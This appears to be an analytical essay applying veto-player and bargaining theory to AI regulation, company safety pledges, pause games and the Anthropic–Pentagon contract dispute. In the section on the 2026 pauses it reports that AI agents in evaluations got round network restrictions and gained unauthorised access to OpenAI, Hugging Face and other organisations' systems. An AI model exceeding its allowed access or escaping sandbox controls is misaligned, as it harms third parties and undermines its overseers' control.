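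Vetoes make large policy changes harder, an effect Tsebelis calls "policy stability" in *Veto Players*. Stability suits developers who want predictable rules, but it is a drawback if AI capabilities change faster than a legislature can amend its laws.

Veto players can also take most of the benefits a committee has to divide. Winter's *Voting and vetoing* (1996) models bargaining in committees where only some members have a veto. In equilibrium, the members without a veto get nothing.

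Suppose three members have a limited number of rounds to divide 10. A proposal needs two votes, one of which must be the chair's. In each round, a member chosen at random makes an offer, and the amount does not shrink if they wait. If there is only one round, whoever makes the offer keeps everything, because the others get nothing by refusing. Each member therefore gets 3.33 on average, so the veto gives the chair no advantage.

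With two rounds, each member expects to get 3.33 by waiting for the second. If the chair makes the first offer, the chair can get either ordinary member's vote by offering 3.33 and keep 6.67. An ordinary member who makes the first offer has to give the chair 3.33, and the other ordinary member gets nothing. On average, the chair therefore expects 4.44 and the others 2.78 each. With ten rounds the chair expects about 8.7, and with more rounds the figure approaches 10. The chair's advantage grows because every agreement needs the chair's vote but only one of the two ordinary members' votes.

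Winter studies two ways to reduce this advantage: setting a deadline and adding members without a veto. In the example, a deadline after one round removes the advantage. With the same deadline and five members instead of three, the chair would make the only offer one time in five and have an expected payoff of 2.

This result applies best to benefits that a committee can give to some members and withhold from others, such as money for AI testing centres. A safety rule, by contrast, protects people whether or not their representative has a veto. An ordinary member who wants strict testing gains from a strict rule even if a more powerful member wrote it.

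### Two-level games

The people who negotiate a deal often need others to approve it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and at Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Constituents can't amend the agreement without reopening the talks, so they compare it with having no agreement.

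Ratification can be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds Senate vote required for a US treaty, but Putnam also counts informal consent. If a government agrees to an austerity programme and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. By the same reasoning, AI developers are among those who must ratify a safety agreement if inspectors cannot work without the developers' cooperation.

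A negotiator's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements that their constituents would ratify. Larger win-sets make a deal more likely because they are more likely to overlap. But a negotiator with a large win-set is also easier to pressure into concessions, because the other side knows that the negotiator's constituents would accept worse terms.

Suppose two governments are negotiating a common standard for testing AI models. One country's legislature would ratify any stringency up to 6, and its government wants the lowest possible. The other country's legislature would ratify anything from 3 upwards, and its government wants the highest possible. They can agree on anything from 3 to 6. If the stricter country then requires a larger majority for ratification, which raises its minimum to 5, only deals from 5 to 6 remain. Its government gains if the talks succeed. If the country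 instead requires unanimity and its minimum rises to 7, no deal is possible.

Constituents who lose little without an agreement will ratify a smaller range of agreements, so their country has a smaller win-set. Putnam therefore expects self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in those they make. A country with its own chips, data centres and leading developers might be in that position in AI talks, unless its voters fear what foreign developers will do without an agreement.

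Disagreement among a country's legislators can make an international agreement easier to reach. Suppose, to adapt one of Putnam's examples, that 45 per cent of legislators would ratify a treaty based on audits but not one based on limits on computing power. Another 45 per cent would ratify only the limits, and the remaining 10 per cent would ratify either. Either treaty would pass with 55 per cent, so the negotiator can accept whichever the other country prefers. If 90 per cent would ratify only audits, the negotiator could accept only the audit treaty.

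Negotiators may also make good-faith promises that they cannot keep. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, US negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress refused to ratify the change. A 1974 trade law later guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on such agreements, partly to reassure America's negotiating partners.

### When tied hands help

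In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that "the power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. If the Panamanians believed him, they had a reason to concede on points that might lose the treaty votes in the Senate.

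The other side has to believe the constraint is real. Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily blame domestic opposition for refusing a deal. A negotiator is in the best position when constituents will certainly ratify the terms on offer but would probably reject anything slightly worse. Before the 1978 Bonn economic summit, President Carter wanted West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, to believe he was in this position on US oil prices. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and later explained his political problems to Schmidt in person. Schmidt came to accept that Carter could not lift price controls immediately but could do so by 1981.

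Tying one's own hands can also make talks fail. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons. In Putnam's account, war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the two countries' win-sets did not overlap.

Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, asks when Schelling's argument holds. He uses a version of Rubinstein's model of alternating offers in which the ratifier can reject an agreement in the hope that the negotiators will return with a better one, as legislatures often can. In most earlier models, the ratifier receives one final offer and compares it with the status quo. A ratifier who dislikes the status quo will then approve whatever the negotiators bring home, and so has no effect on the deal.

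In the earlier example of that model, two equally patient parties divided 10, and the one that responded to the first offer got about 4.74. Suppose the parties are governments, and the responder's legislature must approve the deal and receives a tiny share of whatever its government wins. Both governments value a payoff next period at 90 per cent of the same payoff now, but the legislature values it at 98 per cent, so it would reject 4.74 and wait. The other government has to offer about 8.3, as if it were bargaining with the legislature directly. If the legislature were less patient than its own government, the need for its approval would not change the deal.

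In Humphreys' model, a ratification requirement helps a negotiator because the ratifier is patient and prefers that negotiator's proposals. If the ratifier gets nothing from either side's proposal, it has no reason to hold out for one of them, so the requirement makes no difference.

Ratifiers can also leave both negotiators worse off. In an example from Humphreys, two negotiators disagree about one issue but both want a second left at zero. Each is impatient enough to accept the other's ideal outcome. The ratifier is very patient and wants both issues set at 1. To win its approval, the negotiator who makes the offer concedes mainly on the second issue, which matters less to that negotiator but a great deal to the other. Their payoffs fall from 10 to 9.7 and from 9 to 8.3.

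A ratifier's priorities therefore affect how much it helps its negotiators. If US negotiators want strict safety audits, senators who want even stricter ones strengthen the negotiators' position. Senators who care more about access to foreign markets may weaken it, because the other government can win their votes with a trade concession and offer less on audits.

Humphreys' results depend on the assumption that everyone, including the ratifier, prefers any possible agreement to none. Many legislators may be content with no AI agreement, because they distrust foreign inspectors or want their own companies to move quickly. Their opposition may improve their government's terms if the other government can concede more and still prefer the agreement to none. Otherwise it makes the talks fail, as in the example where the legislature's minimum rose to 7.

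### The Congress elected in November 2026

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will be able to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans must join them even if no Democrat defects. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require more Republican votes.

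| Step | Votes needed if all members vote | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Overriding a veto would require votes from a quarter of Republican senators but less than a fifth of Republican representatives, so an override is probably harder in the Senate. If Republican senators are ranked from most to least willing to regulate AI, the fourth decides whether a bill gets a vote, and the eleventh decides whether it can survive a veto.

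Suppose, as before, that current federal law is at 1, House leaders want 8 and the president wants 2. The fourth Republican senator wants 3 and would accept up to 5. The president would sign anything up to 3. If the eleventh Republican senator wants 2.5, that senator would accept up to 4. If enough House Republicans would too, Congress can pass a rule of 4 over the president's objection. If the eleventh senator wants only 1.5, Congress can override a veto only for rules up to 2, so House leaders do better to propose 3, which the president will sign.

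Democrats could remove the 60-vote requirement by changing the Senate's rules with a simple majority, but that would not help in this example, because the fourth Republican would already accept 5. The tighter limit comes from the president and the senators who could override him. Overriding him may also be harder than the scale implies, because Republican senators who like a bill may not want to defeat a president of their own party.

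Given this arithmetic, Congress will probably pass a narrow frontier AI bill or none. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, similarly expects light, narrowly targeted legislation to have the best chance, because any bill must survive a presidential veto. Cato also prefers such legislation, but its prediction doesn't depend on that preference. A serious accident could prove the prediction wrong by changing what the president or the eleventh Republican would accept.

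Vetoes also protect state laws. Suppose laws in California and New York set the effective rule for frontier developers at 6. If Congress considers only how strict the rule should be, the president can block a federal law that would make it stricter, and Democratic leaders can block one that would weaken it. Developers who benefited from gridlock before the state laws now need Congress to act if they want a weaker rule.

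Party leaders and committee chairs have power over which bills reach a vote. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the panel to protect their jurisdictions. If several committees keep jurisdiction over AI, each may be able to delay a bill or demand changes before it reaches the Senate.

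A proposer can also choose a text that suits one chamber but not the other. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. She doesn't need his vote to pass it in the House, but his support might help persuade the four Republican senators needed to end debate, or a president who could veto it.

### Buying consent

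These calculations treat a bill as a single number, but politicians routinely offer each other other benefits in return for votes. Carter's White House promised public works projects to help persuade wavering senators to ratify the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam argues that such offers work best on people who are close to changing their vote, so a small benefit for an undecided senator may achieve more than a large one for the whole country.

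Linking issues can also create options that domestic politicians could not produce alone. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, while Carter promised to lift price controls on oil. American legislators who opposed higher oil prices might accept them in return for export jobs. The summit could offer that trade, but legislators could not arrange it themselves because they could not make foreign economies grow faster.

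In Congress, sponsors can attach a measure to a bill that few members want to see fail. In November, lawmakers sought to add restrictions on selling AI chips to China to the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties supported the idea. In the earlier example, the president would accept no AI rule stricter than 3. If sponsors attached the rule to a defence bill whose failure he would count as a loss of 3 points, he would accept a rule as strict as 6.

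Another possible trade is a stricter national rule in exchange for replacing state laws. Suppose the state laws have a stringency of 6, and the president and the fourth Republican senator each consider the conflicts among those laws as bad as 3 more points of stringency. Both would then accept a single national rule as strict as 9, so House leaders could propose their ideal of 8 and get it. This works only if the national rule replaces the state laws. Cato describes a narrow version of this trade, in which federal law displaces state rules only on the issues it covers. Trahan's revised bill would displace only state laws that are less strict, so it offers less to people who want a single rule.

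A veto player can still refuse the whole package or demand more concessions. The president can veto a defence bill because of the AI rule attached to it, and he risks little by threatening to do so if he expects Congress to remove the rule afterwards. Senators who see their colleagues winning concessions have a reason to hold out for their own. Putnam adds that a negotiator may seek a better offer by pretending to doubt whether the other side can ratify a deal.

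The Bonn agreement also had domestic support that a frontier AI bill may lack. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Chancellor Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and let others push him into it. Linking issues helped people who already wanted a change to overcome their opponents. It might also help Republicans who privately support AI safety rules, but a linked deal would have to offer much more to win over those who strongly oppose them.

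Formal work gives the objection more force in bodies that decide by majority vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who can make several proposals in turn, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. When there are enough issues to trade, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial status quo, even though the voters look ahead. A majority is easier to manipulate than a single veto player because the agenda setter can replace one supporter with another. A president whose veto Congress cannot override can reject every proposal and keep current law, so any deal has to leave him at least as well off as current law does.

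## Commitments decided inside a company

A company's safety policy faces far fewer vetoes than a bill in Congress. Management drafts the policy, approves it, decides how it applies in hard cases and can rewrite it. A company can therefore adopt or drop a strict commitment quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists five versions between September 2023 and February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than five months later.

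### Who has leverage over management

The board can dismiss the chief executive, but that power may have little effect if staff and investors side with management. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and he returned as chief executive within a week. Founders who still run their companies, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, are hard to replace for similar reasons.

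Investors have leverage because developers need their money and have already promised to spend a great deal of it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, while preparing to list its shares. Many of those agreements run for years, so leaving the computing capacity idle is expensive. The paper concludes that investors won't let the companies slow down. That may be too strong, since investors would also lose from a disaster their own company caused.

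Researchers are difficult to replace, and they can resign, speak publicly or both. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether safety methods hold up, stayed. He put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Resigning draws attention to a danger, but management faces less internal pressure if the most worried people leave. Staff can also appeal to outsiders without resigning, for example through an open letter.

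Large customers can refuse to buy unless the developer accepts their terms. They may want stricter safeguards than the developer offers, or looser ones, as the US military did in the dispute described below.

None of these groups necessarily has a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking each developer who can stop a training run or a release, rather than just recommend stopping it, and whether the decision would stand if competitors continued. They want the answer to include a named person, a date, a measurable number and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. Their model is a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any one station is enough to halt the launch. A developer that adopted this rule would create a veto player inside the company, though management could later abolish the position.

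### The pause game

A developer that considers pausing has to think about what its rivals will do. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause training until their safeguards improve. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both continue, each gets 2. A developer that pauses alone gets 0, while its rival gets t, the value of being the only one still training. The table gives one developer's payoff.

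| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Developer continues | t | 2 |

With t = 3, a developer that is sure its rival will pause should pause too, because pausing brings 4 and continuing brings 3. If it is sure the rival will continue, it should also continue, because that brings 2 and pausing brings 0. It is therefore stable for both to pause or for both to continue, and game theorists call this an assurance game. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing brings 4p on average and continuing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), so the developer should pause only if p is at least two thirds.

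With t = 5, each developer does better by continuing whatever its rival does: it gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival pauses, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival continues. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer a joint pause, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring each developer about the other's intentions doesn't help, because a developer that trusts its rival to pause still does better by continuing.

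t depends on how long a lead lasts, how readily customers switch and how likely a developer is to harm itself by going too fast. The companies may disagree about its value. An executive who thinks the first company to automate AI research will win the whole market sees a prisoner's dilemma, while one who expects rivals to catch up in six months may see an assurance game.

An escape clause changes these calculations. A developer that promises to pause "unless a rival goes ahead" can restart once it sees a rival continuing. If it sees this immediately, it gets 2 instead of 0. With t = 3, it then loses nothing by offering to pause, even if it thinks the rival probably won't pause.

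The clause also works as a threat. If both developers have made the same conditional promise and each can see the other's breaches immediately, a developer that goes ahead gets a payoff of 2, because its rival restarts. So both do better to keep pausing, even with t = 5.

A developer might train in secret for a while. Suppose each month brings the payoffs above, both developers value next month's payoff at 90 per cent of this month's, and both train permanently once a breach is discovered. With t = 5, a developer gains by cheating if it stays hidden for eleven months, but not if the rival discovers it within ten. This gives the rival a long time to detect cheating, but it assumes that the cheater's advantage disappears on discovery. If secret training gives a lasting lead worth 4 or more a month, the threat to resume training does not deter cheating.

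| Commitment | With t = 3 | With t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause whatever rivals do | Lasts if the developer is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will pause | The developer gains by breaking it |
| Pause unless a rival goes ahead, when breaches are visible at once | Lasts | Lasts if the rival has made the same promise |
| Pause unless a rival goes ahead, when breaches stay hidden | Depends on trust, like the unconditional promise | The developer gains by breaking it |
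| Publish safety plans and risk reports | Lasts if publishing is cheap | Lasts if publishing is cheap |

More rivals make a pause harder to sustain. If a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is only 59 per cent. That is below two thirds, so if a single holdout would spoil the pause, the developer shouldn't promise an unconditional pause even when t = 3.

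### Why Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This was a promise to pause if necessary, whatever rivals did. Version 3.0 replaced Version 2.2 on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The game represents this outcome as a payoff of 0 for pausing alone. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

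The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI systems that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong case that even people backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports with at least one outside reviewer. It says it cannot, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

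Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company calls "not hard commitments", and Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress on them. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough.

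In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the reports and the roadmap but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a promise it wouldn't follow, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

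The pause game gives that worry some support. In it, a rival facing t = 3 pauses if it puts the chance of Anthropic pausing at 70 per cent, but continues if the new policy lowers that estimate to 50 per cent. The effect is smaller if rivals never fully believed the old pledge. They had reason to doubt it, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers weren't making similar commitments.

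Management also decides whether the condition for a conditional promise has been met. It must judge whether rivals' safeguards are comparable, often from incomplete information, and it gains commercially if it decides they are not. An outside body could make that judgment instead, but the company would have to give it the authority.

Other developers had written competitor clauses before Anthropic's change. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause is easier to check because it requires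 a particular event and a public statement, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's judgment.

These clauses may also protect developers from fines. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, but a developer that uses an exception written into the framework has arguably not broken it.

Rost writes that the most capable AI systems are actually governed through voluntary commitments, which have the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compares. He warns that his comparison can't show whether the commitments are weak because outsiders struggle to evaluate such capable systems or because the laboratories chose to make them voluntary.

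### The pauses of 2026

Developers paused some of their work in 2026, although no law required it. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, until it had better safeguards. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer.

The pauses followed accidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

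A company that has just lost control of its own agents has reasons to stop even if its rivals carry on, because it could face lawsuits, lose customers or suffer a worse accident. In the game, these risks lower the payoff from continuing. If an accident cut that payoff by 3 whatever the rival did, a developer with t = 5 would get 2 by continuing while its rival paused and −1 if both continued. It would pause in both cases. The 2026 pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will stop briefly to fix their own failures, but weaker evidence that a developer would stop for months over a danger that falls mostly on other people.

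The accidents also show how hard it is to detect a breach. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If a company can take two months to understand what is happening on its own network, a rival watching from outside may need much longer.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, endorsed Amodei's view. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details still needed work.

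Evaluators could help most in an assurance game. With t = 3, a developer that sees a 50 per cent chance of its rival pausing expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from continuing, so it continues. If credible evaluators inside the rival's offices raise that chance to 80 per cent, it expects 3.2 from pausing and 2.8 from continuing, so it pauses. With t = 5, even an 80 per cent chance leaves it expecting more from continuing (4.4) than from pausing (3.2). Evaluators would then help only by exposing breaches fast enough for rivals to respond. In either case, they must be free to report what they see to someone outside the company.

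They would also need independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people who are paid by a developer or answer to it can't provide a real check on it. They add that at most laboratories today an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Later in September, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House accord, which promises an external auditor, but such an auditor has no power to halt training either.

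Amodei himself thinks the perceived need to keep a lead over China limits how far developers in democracies can slow down together, and that a global agreement is unlikely. In the game's terms, an agreement between American companies leaves out a player whose decision still affects their payoffs.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers first publish who has the power to stop a system and how long building and checking take, which they can do alone. A contract could later give an outsider the power to stop it, and a law could then make the arrangement permanent. They examined fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to second signatures, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But a list of familiar mechanisms probably leaves out first steps that led nowhere, so it can't show how often this approach succeeds.

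### Competition law

Even if both developers prefer a joint pause, agreeing to one could violate US antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. Courts could see a promise between rivals to delay their products as that kind of agreement.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. An AI pause differs in some ways, since it might last only until the developers passed a particular test, and a court might weigh its benefits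 against its harms. Few general counsels would want their company to be the first to test this in court. European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits meet certain conditions, including a fair share for consumers.

Developers can cooperate with less legal risk by sharing safety research, helping an open standards body write tests, or jointly asking a legislature to impose a rule on all of them. Each can also adopt and publish its own policy. That policy can include a competitor clause, which announces what the company will do if others pause and requires no agreement with them. Even so, a regulator could treat a series of public offers and replies as evidence of an agreement. Congress could remove this uncertainty with an exemption, but the bargaining would then have to get past everyone in Washington with the power to block it.

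### The contract as a venue

A developer can also make a safety commitment in a contract with a customer. Each side can refuse to sign, and either can enforce the contract once both have signed. The largest dispute so far over such terms was between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The facts here come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

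US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited other uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither see directly how the Department used the models nor enforce the policy technically.

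In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Over the following months Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

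At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said the Department had many other vendors and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

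Hegseth's threats were meant to make refusing worse for Anthropic. Suppose the contract was worth 2 to Anthropic, and giving up the two limits would have meant a loss of 5 in reputation, staff and principle. Accepting is worth −3 and walking away is worth 0, so Anthropic walks away. If walking away also brings a designation that loses it business worth 4, it should accept. But Anthropic could challenge the designation in court. If it thought it had an even chance of winning, its expected loss from refusing would be 2, which is less than the 3 it would lose by accepting, so it would still refuse. In this example it gives in only if it thinks its chance of winning is below 25 per cent.

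The courts have since reached different results under two statutes. In March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the broader ban, writing that the Department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before punishing it. She also noted that the Department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling it a security risk.

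The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the California case depended on a statute that requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", whereas the statute in the D.C. Circuit case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the supplier's motive.

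The majority thought the Department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence as Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The evidence of refusals seems weak given Lin's findings. The agency in the episode she examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and gave him considerable deference on national security.

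On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. A rehearing would not settle the matter, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors using Claude in work for the Department face legal risk and disruption unless and until Anthropic wins.

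The government still wants Anthropic's products. In early December, Anthropic made its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. If agencies can't easily get that help elsewhere, excluding Anthropic harms the government as well as the company.

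### Who should set the limits

The government's case against supplier limits can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. In a democracy, officials who answer to voters should decide how the state uses force and surveillance.
2. The law already says which uses are permitted.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from those officials.

The conclusion is that suppliers should sell AI to the government for any lawful use. Michael made a similar point after the September ruling, when he welcomed the prospect that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

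Anthropic accepts that the Department makes military decisions. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, also thinks a chief executive shouldn't settle such questions, but he wants international institutions to have a larger role in settling them. He points out that a company can withdraw its limits at any time, and that most of the people affected have no say in a contract between a government and a supplier.

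The claim that the law already sets the limits is weaker. Legislators wrote surveillance law when analysing information about millions of people took far more labour, and Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. A defender of the government can answer that Congress should change the law, but that may take years, and the Department will be using the models in the meantime.

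Whether a supplier's refusal takes a decision away from officials depends on what alternatives they have. If the Department has many other vendors, as Hegseth said, Anthropic's refusal doesn't stop it from doing anything. The refusal is closer to a veto if Claude is much better than its rivals or already embedded in military systems. Alais quotes a former Pentagon AI chief who called Claude the most widely deployed AI system in the US military. The Department can also legitimately worry that a model will refuse an order in mid-operation, but it could address this by testing the model or choosing another.

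Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the government should control its own operations, not that a company must supply whatever the government wants. A supplier can ordinarily refuse a buyer's terms, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected that the ruling makes contractors choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a security threat. Seventeen former national security officials have told the court that no company can keep a safety commitment under those conditions, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

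The supplier's case is strongest when it is about what the product can do. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails. Wang, who promotes his own system for controlling AI agents, argues that the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences should have the final say over it. But he accepts that developers should control access to dangerous capabilities. On that view, Anthropic had good grounds to refuse a use that Claude was unfit for, but weaker grounds to judge particular operations, which it said it had never tried to do.

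The right to refuse may not protect the limits for long if other suppliers will accept the Department's terms. Developers then face a version of the pause game, in which a company that holds out alone loses the contract to a rival. Refusing together would give them more leverage, but competition law makes that risky. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Developers would be seeking safety terms instead of money, but a court might not accept that distinction.

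The limits have not disappeared. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, with what Alais calls "apparently similar safeguards". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If those terms are as strict in practice as they sound, the Department was willing to accept limits from a supplier after all. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, which would move decisions about them from private contracts to Congress.

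## Voluntary commitments made under the threat of law

Companies sometimes accept costly safety limits that no law or contract requires. They may want to reassure customers, investors or staff. They may also expect a law to follow if they refuse, and prefer limits they helped to write. Economists modelled this second motive in the 1990s, mainly to explain why firms cut pollution that the law still allowed. Their models help explain two sets of AI commitments, one made in Washington and one in Brussels.

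### The background-threat model

A background threat is the chance that a law will follow if companies refuse to make voluntary commitments or make weak ones. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator that offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement. If the firm refuses, the legislature imposes a law with probability p. In the model with a single firm, there is always an agreement that the firm and the regulator both prefer to leaving the outcome to the legislature. The firm generally has to promise more when p is higher. Segerson and Miceli published a journal article on the same subject, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, in 1998.

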